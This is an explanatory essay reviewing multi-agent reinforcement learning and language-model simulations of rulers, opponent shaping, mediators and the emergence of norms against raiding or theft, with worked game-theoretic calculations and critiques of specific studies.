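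Suppose all entries start at zero, α is 0.5, and an agent with four squares receives 14 points for a raid. All four agents then raise their entry for the same move by 7. If the mover finds that raiding earns points, the others learn that too, and Long accepts that sharing alone could lead the agents to mutual raiding. The clearest benefit of sharing is that each agent makes about four times as many updates, which helps on a board where plain Q-learners had far too little experience.

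The printed rule is flawed because it swaps the agents' positions but not their land. When agent A steps onto its own land, B's copy of the move has B stepping onto A's land. That is a raid, but B learns to expect only the reward A got for farming. When A raids B, B's copy has B stepping onto its own land and collecting a raid bonus. If the program follows the printed rule, these errors bias the agents toward peace, since they make some raids look less profitable and some farming more profitable. Swapping the land as well would fix this.

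### The original opponent-learning awareness

Long calls this addition opponent learning awareness, a name borrowed from a method that Foerster, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). The original method, LOLA, works quite differently. A LOLA agent estimates how its own behaviour will affect what the other agent learns next and adjusts it to steer that learning in its own favour, without copying anything.

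Suppose agent 1's policy depends on a set of adjustable numbers θ₁ and agent 2's on θ₂, and let V₁ and V₂ be the discounted totals that the two can expect. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁, treating θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the next learning step it expects agent 2 to take. For small steps this gives the rule

change in θ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

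Here ∇₁ and ∇₂ are gradients with respect to θ₁ and θ₂, and δ and η are the two agents' step sizes. The first term is ordinary learning. The second combines how much agent 2's policy affects agent 1 with how much agent 1 can change the direction of agent 2's learning.

A simplified raid shows what the second term does. A neighbour raids with probability x, and the victim retaliates on its next turn with probability y. Leaving out land and farm income, the neighbour's expected payoff is x(b − γLy) and the victim's is x(−L + γby). An ordinary learner's incentive to retaliate more often is γbx, which approaches zero as raids become rare. LOLA adds ηγL(L − γby) to this incentive. With b = 10, L = 25, γ = 0.99 and no retaliation so far, the added term is about 619η, however rare the raids are. The LOLA agent learns to retaliate because retaliation makes raiding less attractive to its neighbour.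 An agent that copied the neighbour's update would learn only that the raid had earned 10 points.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in an endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Over 50 training runs, LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, 81% of the time and averaged −1.06 per round. Ordinary learners learned it 20.8% of the time and averaged −1.98. A self-interested agent also has a reason to adopt LOLA even if its opponent doesn't. Against an ordinary learner, a LOLA agent averaged −1.28, while another ordinary learner averaged −1.99.

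The method also worked on a grid, in the Coin Game. Picking up any coin earns a player 1 point, but the other player loses 2 if the coin is their colour. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when the agents had to infer each other's policies from behaviour instead of reading them directly.

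*COLA* (2022) criticises LOLA's assumption that the other agent is an ordinary learner. This is false when two LOLA agents meet, and each then tries to shape the other without accounting for being shaped in return. *LOQA* (2024) adapts opponent shaping to opponents that learn values for their actions, as the agents in the Civilization Game do. None of these methods needs a ruler, and the agents remain free to defect at every step.

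### The vote and the payments

In Long's game, the agents vote each time all four have had a turn. A new action, "defer", counts as a vote for the ruler. If a majority (at least three of the four) choose it, all four must defer until the next vote. A deferring agent stays where it is and collects the income from its land. If the vote fails, the agents play an ordinary round.

The ruler then pays or fines each agent according to the result:

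| | Vote passes | Vote fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent voted to defer | +10 | −10 |
| Agent voted against | +10 | 0 |

These numbers come from the reward formula, but the description of the experiment gives a bonus of 15 and a fine of 10. Anyone rebuilding the game has to check the code to see which bonus produced the results.

The fine applies to agents that voted for the ruler when too few others did, and it represents the danger of disarming alone. Neither version fines an agent for raiding, so the experiment can't show whether a ruler can deter raiders by threatening to punish them, which was the main task Hobbes gave his ruler.

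The payoffs make voting an assurance problem, in which deferring is worthwhile only if enough other agents are likely to defer. An agent's vote changes the result only when exactly two of the other three defer. If fewer than two do, an agent that votes to defer loses 10 points. Suppose the other agents all defer with the same probability, and a free round is about as violent as random play. Deferring is then worthwhile if that probability is at least 50% with a bonus of 10, or 43% with a bonus of 15. An agent that chooses at random among "defer" and the two to four moves open to it defers only 20 to 33% of the time, so at first a self-interested agent would do better to vote against the ruler.

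The learning rule helps the agents overcome this obstacle. When a vote passes, an agent that voted against it also receives the bonus, and a plain Q-learner would credit that bonus to voting against. Long's program instead updates the agent's table as if the agent had deferred, so the agents never learn that they can collect the bonus while leaving the others to vote for the ruler.

### Why the raids stopped

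Long ran three trials of 250,000 steps and compared Hobbesian Q-learners with plain Q-learners and random players. The Hobbesian learners' collective score rose quickly and stayed high, while the plain learners' score improved slowly and erratically. Among the Hobbesian learners, the number of invasions per 2,500 steps fell to zero, and successful votes became frequent and steady. Long also tracked one agent's actions and found that it gradually stopped moving around the board and came to defer reliably.

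That last result shows that the agents had learned to choose an action that stops everyone from moving, rather than to move around without entering their neighbours' land. If each of four agents independently defers 90% of the time, about 95% of votes pass. Raids would then fall by about 95% even if the agents raided as often as before whenever they could move. The number of raids per free move is a better measure because it leaves out the frozen rounds.

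Freezing the board also makes learning much easier. Plain Q-learners struggle because they keep meeting new states. After a successful vote the board doesn't change, so the agents vote again from the same position, having just learned that deferring there gives them at least 10 points. Two successful votes in a row could be enough to start a loop in which they keep deferring. It takes two because the state also records the result of the last vote. The loop becomes hard to break once random moves are rare. It would explain the fast convergence even if the agents had learned nothing about the trillions of other states.

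The plain Q-learners had little chance to enter such a loop. They could vote, and they received the same bonus when a vote succeeded, but the program didn't use that bonus to update their tables. The comparison is between agents that learned from a large bonus for deferring and agents that didn't, so the bonus alone might explain the difference.

If the collective score includes the ruler's bonuses, it also exaggerates the benefits of peace. The text says that the ruler's rewards applied to both groups, but the graph's caption lists only land, invasion bonuses and invasion penalties. Four peaceful agents earn 16 points per round from their land. A successful vote adds 40 points, or 60 at the higher bonus, which the game creates rather than takes from other agents. With the yes-or-no raid flag, four agents that raid on every turn lose about 14 points per round, so replacing constant war with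 peace gains the group about 30 points per round. A ruler that had to fund the bonuses by taxing its subjects could not collect enough points.

Long did not test the three additions separately and leaves this to future work. In the results, Long attributes the stable outcome to sharing and its speed to the ruler's payments, but in the later discussion he attributes the speed to voting. Without separate tests, either explanation for the speed could be right.

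### A commonwealth of language-model agents

The agents in the Civilization Game have to renew their ruler's authority at every vote. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Leviathan*, built a society of nine agents in which submission is permanent. Each agent is run by GPT-3.5, an early language model from OpenAI. There is no grid, so agents have quantities of land but no borders or neighbours. Each starts with 10 units of land and 2 of food, and eats 1 unit of food a day.

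Once a day, each agent chooses to farm, rob, trade or donate. A day's farming yields

food = land × U

where U is a random number between 0 and 1. A robber tries to take food or land, and its target either resists or concedes. If the target resists, the chance that agent A beats agent B depends on their strengths s:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equally matched agents each win half the time, and an agent stronger by 1 wins 73% of the time. The winner gains social status and either food or land, and the loser loses them.

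If the target concedes, the robber becomes its superior. The superior may take whatever it likes from the subordinate and is supposed to protect it from others. Dai and colleagues say the agents have formed a commonwealth once every agent answers to the same superior, directly or through a chain of other superiors.

All four runs in the first version of the study ended with a single ruler, in one case on day 21. The version revised in October 2026 reports averages over 85 runs:

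| Share of all actions | Before a single ruler | Under a single ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 0.391 | 0.037 |
| Farming | 0.477 | 0.737 |
| Trade (the remainder) | 0.132 | 0.226 |

Agents normally remember their last 30 interactions. Agents that could remember only one had still formed no commonwealth after more than 90 days, and they tended to repeat aggressive actions until they ran out of resources. Dai and colleagues conclude that agents need to remember their defeats before they will submit.

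On average, robbers waited longer before robbing again if their target had resisted than if it had conceded. Resistance may have deterred them, as it would deter rational raiders. But a target that concedes becomes a subordinate that can't refuse the next robbery, so robbers may also have robbed again sooner after a concession because they had an easier victim.

### Why one ruler was bound to emerge

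The society starts with nine independent agents. Each time one of them concedes to another, the number of independent agents falls by one, and it can't rise again because a concession can't be undone. If a leader concedes, its subordinates also pass to the new superior. As long as there is always some chance that an independent agent will concede to another, a single ruler must eventually emerge.

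Even agents that choose at random would get there. Suppose each independent agent robs another independent agent on one day in three, and the target concedes half the time. With k independent agents left, about k/6 of them concede per day, so going from nine to one takes roughly

6 × (1/9 + 1/8 + … + 1/2) ≈ 11 days

That is faster than the language-model run that took 21 days. Dai and colleagues varied the agents' aggressiveness, strength and number, found that most of these settings hardly affected the results, and took this as a sign that the model is robust. The same results would also be expected if the concession rule produces a ruler whatever the agents are like. A run with random agents would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

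The drop in robbery also follows partly from the rules. Under their prompt, subordinates may not act against their superior and may deal only with members of their own group. Part of the general prompt allows agents to rob those who are not subordinates. These instructions leave subordinates in a full commonwealth with nobody to rob, so only the ruler still has legitimate targets. If the ruler robbed someone on one day in three, that would account for all the remaining robbery, which is 0.037 of the nine agents' actions.

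### Robbery without hunger

Food is plentiful in the simulation by Dai and colleagues, although they describe its starting conditions as natural scarcity. Ten units of land yield an average of 5 units of food per day of farming, and an agent eats 1 unit a day. An agent that farmed every day and was left alone would have less than a 1% chance of ever falling below 1 unit. It could farm one day in five and still feed itself on average. Even before a single ruler emerged, when agents farmed on 47.7% of their turns, equal holdings of land would have produced about 2.4 units of food per agent per day.

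Robbery is also a poor way to get food at first. No agent starts with more than 2 units, so on the first day even a successful robbery of food brings in less than an average harvest. Stealing land could benefit an agent in the long run, but agents don't need to do it to avoid hunger.

The prompts, printed in the appendices, are a better explanation. They tell agents that they are "not restrained by any ethical considerations" and should pursue pleasure and status. According to the prompts, successful robbery brings status but farming does not. An agent with less than 1 unit of food has to rob to survive, even if it has enough land to feed itself by farming. The prompts also say that agents can gain food by robbing "in the beginning". An initial state of war under these instructions is weak evidence that agents would start a war without them.

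The effect of memory has a similar source. The prompt instructs a robbed agent not to concede if it has never lost to this robber before, and presents conceding as the correct option only after many losses. An agent that remembers a single event can't know that it has lost many times, so it follows the instructions by resisting. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the result is consistent with the prompt. They would have to repeat the memory experiment without this advice to find out whether agents learn to submit from defeat itself.

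Another experiment varied top-p, a setting that limits a language model to its more probable next words. At low values, which make the answers most predictable, the agents only robbed and resisted, and a commonwealth became less likely. The first version of the paper called this setting intelligence, but the revised version more accurately calls it behavioural predictability. The model's most probable response was apparently to keep fighting, and the concessions that ended the war may have depended on less probable answers.

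The revised paper claims only that its prompts and rules together can produce a "structurally Hobbesian" pattern, and the results support that. The results don't show that language models would invent a ruler to escape violence if the prompts didn't encourage violence and the rules didn't make submission permanent.

### Testing a ruler fairly

A fair test would first separate the effects of the vote, the payments and shared learning. In the Civilization Game, the payments depend on the vote, so there are six possible versions: no vote, a vote without payments, or a vote with payments, each with or without shared learning. Long ran plain Q-learners without a vote, plain Q-learners that could vote but didn't learn from the payments, and agents with all three additions. Long didn't run sharing alone, sharing with an unpaid vote, or a paid vote without sharing. A paid vote without sharing would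 be the most informative, because it would show whether agents simply learn to vote for a bonus. The equivalent test for *Artificial Leviathan* would change the prompts and the concession rule one at a time.

The ruler should also leave agents able to raid and fine those that do. Suppose it charges a fine F, catches a share d of raids, and wrongly fines a share e of peaceful moves. If no land changes hands, a raid on a neighbour that won't retaliate stops being worthwhile when

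(d − e) F ≥ b

With a bonus of 10 and a fine of 25, the ruler has to fine raiders at least 40 percentage points more often than peaceful agents to deter raids. A ruler that fines 60% of raids and 20% of peaceful moves just meets this condition, but a peaceful agent then loses an average of 5 points per turn to mistaken fines, more than it earns from four squares.

Long suggests weakening the ruler in much this way, for instance by having it act only once every n times, to see when the agents return to raiding. Such runs could also test Hobbes's view that life under any ruler, however harsh, is better than life without one. If the program counts every raid, a ruler that kept perfect peace would raise the score of each of four agents by up to 15 points per round, from −11 to 4. If the ruler took more than that from each agent, they would be better off at war. A ruler would be worth much less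 if the agents could keep the peace through retaliation.

Finally, agents need to be able to leave. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires that the mechanisms it tests keep players free to act as they would in the original game and create no extra payoffs. The ruler in the Civilization Game fails both conditions, because it freezes agents that voted against it and creates the bonuses it gives out.

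A ruler can meet both conditions and still bring peace. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes a mediator that acts only for agents that delegate to it. Each agent chooses an action and whether to delegate. If at least two delegate, the mediator looks for actions that would give them the highest total reward without leaving any of them worse off than under the actions they chose.

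In the one-shot raiding game with a farm income of 8, mutual raiding gives each agent −7. If both agents choose to raid but delegate to the mediator, it can have them both farm instead, and each gets 8 points. Neither gains by withdrawing, because it would get −7 again. This arrangement works only if both agents chose to raid. If one chose to farm, the mediator would have to let the other's raid go ahead, because the raider would lose 10 points if it were stopped.

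McAleer and colleagues compared this mediator with one that uses the delegating agents to punish any agent that doesn't delegate. In Cleanup, the river-cleaning game, learning agents always delegated to the first mediator and earned much more than with the punishing one. In randomly generated games with many actions, very few agents delegated to the punishing mediator. Agents lose reward when they punish others, and while agents are still exploring, there is usually someone to punish.

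The researchers also tested a mediator that could make mistakes. In a simulated restaurant-booking service, it used public ratings to estimate what each customer wanted. When its estimates were poor, customers stopped delegating, and their results fell back to roughly what they had been without it. The right to leave thus limited the damage from a badly informed ruler. With more than two agents, though, staying out can sometimes be at least as good as delegating, whatever the others do, so a ruler that works with two raiders might not work with four.

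*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the mediator a learning agent too, as Long proposed for the ruler. The mediator's reward is the sum of the rewards of the agents that have committed to it. Every k steps, each agent decides whether to commit for the next k steps or play independently. On the raiding board, this choice could replace the majority vote. Three agents could then accept a ruler without binding the fourth, and the ruler would have to learn to protect them from that agent.

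Agents could also agree on compensation without a ruler. Tewolde and colleagues test contracts in which players agree in advance on payments to one another that depend on what each does. Two raiders could agree that whoever raids gives the victim more than 10 points, which would make a single raid unprofitable without adding points to the game. Tewolde and colleagues tried contracts, mediators, repeated play and reputations on six recent language models in four social dilemmas. The models consistently defected without any of these mechanisms, and cooperated most with contracts and mediators.

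## Testing whether agents have formed a norm against raiding

Raids can stop for at least four reasons, and counting raids doesn't show which one applies. The agents may be unable to raid, as when a vote freezes the board. They may be deterred because victims retaliate and raiding gains them nothing overall. They may follow a convention, a shared rule about who gives way to whom. Or they may hold a norm, in which case they also punish agents that break the rule, even when someone else was the victim.

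Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau (2008), in *Norm Emergence Under Constrained Interactions in Diverse Societies*, quote standard definitions of conventions and norms. The philosopher David Lewis says people follow a convention because it is in each person's interest to do so as long as everyone else does. The political scientist Robert Axelrod says a norm exists to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and are often punished when seen doing otherwise. Driving on the right is a convention in Lewis's sense, since a driver who ignores it risks a crash even if nobody punishes them. A ban on raiding in the Civilization Game needs more support, such as punishment, because a raid benefits the raider immediately.

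An older approach in sociology counts any regular behaviour as a norm. Saam and Harrer (1999) object in *Simulating Norms, Social Inequality, and Functional Change in Artificial Societies* that this approach can't distinguish people who obey a rule from people who are avoiding a sanction or acting out of habit. Long's measure, invasions per hundred moves, can't make this distinction either.

### Tests for each explanation

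In each test, the researcher changes one thing about a peaceful group and counts raids again. Unless the test is about learning, the researcher should switch learning off first, because agents that keep learning may start or stop raiding for new reasons during the test.

The simplest test is to remove whatever might be preventing raids. In Long's game with a ruler, that means taking away the option to defer and letting the trained agents move. If they raid about as often as random players, the vote had been preventing the raids and the agents had learned nothing about borders.

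The researcher can also add one scripted agent that raids whenever it can, and record how much it earns and which agents respond. If it outscores the farmers, each agent had an incentive to raid, and the others may not have discovered raiding. If its victims hit back and it earns less than a farmer, the agents have a reason not to raid. If agents it hasn't raided also hit it, they may be enforcing a norm.

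Bystanders' behaviour is hard to interpret in the Civilization Game because hitting a raider is itself a raid and earns 10 points, so a bystander may attack a raider only because the raider is next to it. The researcher should compare how often bystanders raid an agent that has just raided someone else with how often they raid an agent in a similar position that hasn't. Only the difference is evidence of sanctioning. The test needs a version of the game that records who raided and counts every raid, since Long's yes-or-no flag does neither. Adding a separate sanctioning action that makes the punisher lose a few points would make the evidence clearer, because an agent that uses it can't be doing so for the loot.

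A newcomer is an untrained learner that joins a group whose policies no longer change. It will raid at first because its random moves cross borders, so the test is to count how many raids it makes before it stops. For comparison, a second newcomer should join farmers that never retaliate, where it is expected to keep raiding.

A newcomer that stops raiding may have been deterred only by its victims' retaliation. To find out, the researcher can make one member of the group passive, so that it never retaliates, and let the others keep learning. Agents that were deterred only by retaliation will learn to raid the passive member, but it should be safe if bystanders punish raids on anyone.

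The researcher can also train several groups separately and then put their members on one board. Restraint based on deterrence should survive the mixing, because hitting back works on strangers too, but restraint based on a convention may not, because the groups may have settled on different rules. Mukherjee and colleagues placed 225 learners on a 15 by 15 grid, where pairs of drivers got 4 points each for choosing the same side of the road and lost 1 point each otherwise. The whole population came to drive on one side, which was left about as often as right over repeated runs. When two rules are equally likely, a single pairing of groups fails to reveal the convention half the time, because both groups have picked the same rule. Five independent pairings would all fail to reveal it only about 3% of the time.

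| Test | Unable to raid | Deterred by victims | Convention | Enforced norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the constraint | Raids begin | No change | No change | No change |
| Add a lone raider | It can't raid either | Victims hit back | Owners fight | Victims and bystanders hit back |
| Add a newcomer | It can't raid either | It learns from its victims | It learns who yields | It learns from victims and bystanders |
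| Make one member passive | No change | Others learn to raid it | Others learn to raid it | Others leave it alone |
| Mix separate groups | No change | Little change | Fights where the rules differ | Agents punish acts that the other group allows |

The columns can overlap. In particular, a convention about possession usually depends on some deterrence, as the best-known example shows.

### Owner keeps, intruder yields

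The biologist John Maynard Smith used a game called Hawk-Dove to explain why animals often settle disputes without a serious fight. Two animals want a prize worth V. A hawk fights for it, and a dove gives way to a hawk. When two hawks meet, each wins half the time and the loser suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by C, so each gets (V − C)/2 on average. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole prize. Two doves each get V/2 on average.

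Now add a third strategy: fight as the owner of the prize, and yield as the intruder. Suppose each animal is the owner in half of its encounters. With a prize of 10 and an injury cost of 25, the average payoffs to the row player are:

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove | Against the owner rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −7.5 | 10 | 1.25 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| **Owner rule** | −3.75 | 7.5 | 5 |

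In a population that follows the owner rule, every encounter ends without a fight and each animal averages 5. A hawk in that population gets 10 whenever it is the owner, but as an intruder it fights the owner and averages −7.5. Its overall average is 1.25, so it would do better to follow the rule. A dove gives up prizes it could have kept, and averages 2.5.

In general, a hawk in this population gets V/2 + (V − C)/4, compared with V/2 for a rule follower, so the rule is stable when C is greater than V. If the prize were worth 30, an intruder would gain 2.5 points on average by fighting, and the convention would collapse.

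The rule also raises everyone's average payoff from 3 points to 5. Without a cue such as ownership, the stable mixture is 40% hawks and 60% doves, since V/C is 0.4, and two hawks meet in 16% of encounters.

The rule "intruder keeps, owner yields" gives exactly the same payoffs as "owner keeps, intruder yields" and is stable under the same condition, which is why respecting ownership counts as a convention. When agents from two groups with opposite rules meet, both fight half the time and both yield the other half. With the numbers above, each averages −1.25, so a lone newcomer whose rule is the opposite of the group's would quickly have a reason to switch.

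Hawk-Dove has the payoffs of Chicken, with greed but no fear, when the loser of a fight loses more than the prize is worth. Long's one-shot game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an intruder gains 10 points whatever the owner does, so the owner rule isn't self-enforcing there. To study the rule on Long's board, a designer could let owners fight intruders on the spot, with even odds and a loss of 25 points for the loser. Intruders would then have a reason to yield, provided the land wasn't too valuable. At a discount factor of 0.99, the loot and the captured square together are worth more than 25 points if the winner expects to hold the square for at least 17 turns.

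### Early simulations of possession

In 1995 Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi published a simulation of a "finder-keeper" norm, under which agents leave food to whoever has a claim to it. Hales (2002), in *Group Reputation Supports Beneficent Norms*, describes the simulation's rules. Fifty agents live on a 10 by 10 grid with 25 items of food, each worth 20 points of strength. An agent needs two turns to prepare its food, during which a neighbour can attack. Both agents lose 4 points in an attack, and the attacker gets the food if it is the stronger of the two. Each new food item belongs to the agent nearest to where it appears.

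Conte and Castelfranchi compared three fixed strategies. Blind agents attack an eater whenever they find no free food nearby. Strategic agents attack only if the eater is no stronger than they are. Norm followers spare any eater that owns its food. When everyone followed the same strategy, the averages over 100 runs of 2,000 rounds were:

| Strategy | Strength per agent | Inequality (standard deviation) | Attacks per run |
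|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 4,287 | 1,443 | 9,235 |
| Strategic | 4,727 | 1,775 | 4,634 |
| Norm follower | 5,585 | 604 | 3,018 |

(Hales describes strength as the total for all 50 agents, but no division of 4,287 points among 50 agents could produce a standard deviation of 1,443. Saam and Harrer describe it as an average, which fits.)

The norm made the group richer, more equal and less violent. But when half the agents were strategic, the norm followers ended with 2,634 points each, less than half of what they had in a group of only norm followers. The strategic agents ended with 5,897 each, more than they earned in a group where everyone was strategic, because they could steal from agents that wouldn't steal back.

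Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci (1998), in *Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance*, tried to shift this cost. In their version, a norm follower remembers which agents attacked it while it was eating its own food and stops respecting their property. In another version, followers also tell trusted neighbours which agents these are. The table shows the average strength of each half of a mixed population.

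| What norm followers do | Norm followers | Strategic agents |
|---|---|---|
| Respect every owner | 2,634 | 5,897 |
| Stop respecting agents that attacked them | 3,764 | 5,973 |
| The same, and share names | 4,734 | 4,968 |

Gossip cut the gap from 2,209 points to 234, but an agent would still have done slightly better as a thief. The average over all agents hardly changed (4,869 without gossip and 4,851 with it), so gossip shifted the burden of the norm onto the strategic agents.

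Hales extended gossip to whole groups, so that one theft gave every member of the thief's group a bad name. Norm followers then outperformed the thieves, but only if each group was made up of all followers or all thieves. In mixed groups, followers stopped respecting one another because of what other members had done, and the norm disappeared.

Saam and Harrer question the model's division into norm followers and thieves. The program never imposes the finder-keeper rule on the strategic agents, so they can't break it. Saam and Harrer argue that in the version with memory, the norm followers are the ones who break the rule, because they stop respecting the property of agents that attacked them. Saam and Harrer also found that the norm's effect on inequality depends on the surrounding rules. When agents could have two children, one of which inherited 90% of the parents' combined strength, the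 norm still reduced attacks. But it also protected inherited advantages, and inequality was now highest among norm followers, at 11,392 compared with 7,662 among blind agents.

Agents in these simulations never change strategy, so the simulations can show the effects of an existing norm but not whether it would spread. *Modelling the Emergence of Possession Norms using Memes* (Flentge, Polani and Uthmann, 2001) studies a norm that can spread or die out. It uses Sugarscape, a simulated landscape in which agents gather sugar, have children and die of hunger or old age, and lets agents claim plots by marking them. One "meme", a behaviour passed from parent to child or between neighbours, made agents mark plots and leave other agents' plots alone. A second meme made those agents punish anyone they saw taking sugar from someone else's plot.

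When agents respected each other's claims, populations often survived 2,000 steps even if each agent needed more than 2 units of sugar a step, because sugar could build up on a plot until its owner returned. Populations that didn't respect claims survived that long only when each agent needed 2 units. At that level of need, though, respecting claims reduced the number of agents the landscape supported by about 150, because some sugar on claimed plots went to waste.

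When half the population started with the possession meme and nobody punished theft, the meme prevailed in only two runs and died out in all the others. Agents that took sugar wherever they found it had more children, so respecting possession was a disadvantage in the short term. In a typical run, the share of respectful agents fell from half to between 10 and 20% as the population grew, and then to zero. The whole population died out soon afterwards.

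Punishment could reverse this. When every respectful agent punished theft, without any loss to itself, a fine of 4 units was enough to establish the norm in many settings. In the populations that survived, every agent ended up respecting claims. The norm did better when agents could see further, because more of them witnessed each theft. If only half of the agents started with the punishing meme, the fine had to be about twice as high.

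Flentge and colleagues then made punishers lose 4 units for each fine of 12. The possession meme spread well at first, but the punishing meme declined from the start because agents could benefit from the protection and leave the punishing to others. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem. Once too few agents punished, respect for property declined as well. A raiding game avoids the problem if reprisals earn loot, as they do in Long's game, but then an observer has trouble telling punishment from robbery.

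The programmers wrote both of these agents' behaviours in advance, and the simulation determined only how far each spread. The agents didn't learn from their own rewards.

### Learning to enforce a rule

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, trained reinforcement learners to follow a food taboo. Twelve agents took turns playing eight-player games on a grid where berries came in 24 colours and were worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous, and a hundred steps after eating it, an agent began earning only 1 point per berry. The delay made the cause hard to discover, and groups without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison.

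In the groups with a taboo, eating the poisonous berry marked an agent with a change of colour that the other agents could see but it could not. Any agent could fire a punishing beam, which took 20 points from the user and 35 from the target. If the target was marked, the user also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15; otherwise the user just lost the 20 points.

The agents first learned to stop firing at unmarked players, then got better at hitting marked ones, and finally ate fewer forbidden berries. This order makes sense because offenders lose nothing by breaking the taboo until others can enforce it. Eating a forbidden berry earns 4 points and being hit loses 35, so an agent does better to avoid even a harmless forbidden berry once the chance of being hit exceeds about 11%.

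Köster and colleagues then added a taboo on a second, harmless berry. Groups with both taboos ate less poison throughout training than groups with only the useful one, and earned more reward in the middle stages. The extra taboo gave agents more practice at punishing offenders, and what they learned from one offence applied to the other. Groups with both taboos also punished more accurately and didn't relapse into hitting unmarked agents, whereas some groups with only the useful taboo did. The advantage in reward had disappeared by the end of training, perhaps because enforcing the harmless-berry taboo took effort and protected nobody.

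The agents learned to recognise the mark, to punish and to comply, but the environment supplied the list of forbidden berries, the mark and the reward for hitting offenders. Bystanders do enforce this rule, but they do it for that reward. The Sugarscape results suggest that enforcement might well fade if punishers lost reward by punishing.

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, had agents learn which acts count as offences instead of giving them a list. Each agent sees every occasion on which one agent could have zapped another, and whether it did. It uses these records to train a classifier, a neural network that predicts from a single image whether the group would punish what an agent has been doing. The agent gets a small internal bonus for zapping another agent when the classifier predicts punishment, and a penalty,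 usually twice as large, for doing so when it doesn't.

One of their test games has sixteen players and three colours of berry. Berries of each colour grow faster when there are more of that colour, so the group does best by planting a single colour. Half the players prefer red and half prefer green, and all would rather eat than plant. A player takes on the colour of the berry it last planted, and turns grey after it eats.

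Over 20 runs, groups with the classifier agreed on a colour more often than ordinary learners did, and they earned more. They zapped each other about as often overall, so the improvement must have come from whom they zapped. To check this, Vinitsky and colleagues compared an agent's chance of being zapped while displaying the group's main colour with its chance while displaying grey or the second most common colour. A study of raiding could use the same comparison, with recent raiders in place of grey agents.

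Some groups settled on planting blue, which no agent preferred. Early on, agents had happened to plant a lot of blue and to punish those who didn't. The classifiers learned this pattern, and the bonus reinforced it. In a raiding game, the same design might produce a norm in favour of raiding if agents happened early on to attack those who stayed at home.

The researchers also used a river-cleaning game to test the design with parts removed. Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves still did better than ordinary learners, but worse than agents with the full public record. In the standard design, the classifier stops learning after 50 million steps. When it kept learning, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. This may be because the classifier stops receiving examples of an offence once it becomes rare, and then no longer classifies it as an offence.

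So these agents learned what counts as an offence, as well as how to punish and comply. The designers gave them an internal reward for punishing along with the group, which avoids the second-order free-rider problem. The designers also added the colours that reveal agents' recent behaviour.

### Inferring a rule without punishment

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) comes closest to studying a rule against entering a neighbour's land. Its world has apples, a river that needs cleaning and a marked territory for each agent. The marks have no physical effect. One rule that experienced agents follow is not to step onto a square with apples in another agent's territory.

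A learner in this world starts with a list of 68 possible norms and a low belief in each. It assumes that everyone else follows the same norms while pursuing their own rewards. For every move it sees, it asks how likely that move would be if a given norm held, and it updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

new belief in the norm ∝ (probability of the observed move if the norm holds) × (old belief)

Suppose an agent walks around a neighbour's apples although the direct route would bring more reward. If it would do this 90% of the time under a ban on entering and 30% of the time without one, one observation raises the probability that there is a ban from 10% to 25%, and four raise it to 90%.

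The learner watched three experienced agents follow five norms for 300 steps. By the end it had identified 83% of the norms in force, whereas learners that rely on trial and error and sanctions need millions of steps to pick up most of them. But only 32% of the norms it believed in were real. For example, it came to believe that agents mustn't move when more than 55% of the river was dirty. Agents kept cleaning the river, so it never got that dirty. A researcher could make the same mistake on a raiding board by inferring a norm against raiding when agents have had no chance to raid.

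Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan also ran a version of the newcomer test. In a group of six, a newcomer that knew no norms replaced each agent that reached the end of its life. The rule against taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Duties such as cleaning the river faded even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because only agents in the right role performed them, so newcomers had few examples to learn from. A rule against raiding might also survive, since every agent can follow it all the time. In another experiment, three learners with no norms to copy still came to agree on some, many of which were useless.

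The agents in these experiments never punish each other. They learn which rules apply, but the designers give them a list of candidate rules, the assumption that everyone shares the same rules, and an internal penalty for breaking them. The shared rules therefore lack the enforcement in Axelrod's definition. A lone raider without the internal penalty could rob the others without any response. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan accept that sanctions matter when a designer can't control what every agent wants.

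### Paying a troublemaker to stay away

The trading game in *Emergent Resource Exchange and Tolerated Theft Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* has no built-in ownership, punishment or internal penalty for breaking rules. Four agents gather two kinds of food by day and crowd around a campfire at night, because they lose points in the dark. They can pick food up and put it down, but they had to learn everything else, including trade.

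In four of five trials, the agents formed two trading pairs. In the fifth, a third agent received some greens and left the traders alone. To find out what the gift achieved, the researchers took control of the agent that gave the greens and withheld them. The third agent then stood in the squares that the traders needed and got in the way of the exchange. So it had left the traders alone because of the gift, rather than out of a general respect for other agents' trades.

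The researchers also made individual agents cheat or steal to see how the others responded. The agents had learned to guard against a partner's cheating much more reliably than against theft by an outsider. An agent made to cheat its own partner had the partner's offer taken back every time, but theft from the other pair succeeded against seven of the eight pairs. Some victims refused to trade again after a theft, and others ignored the thief altogether.

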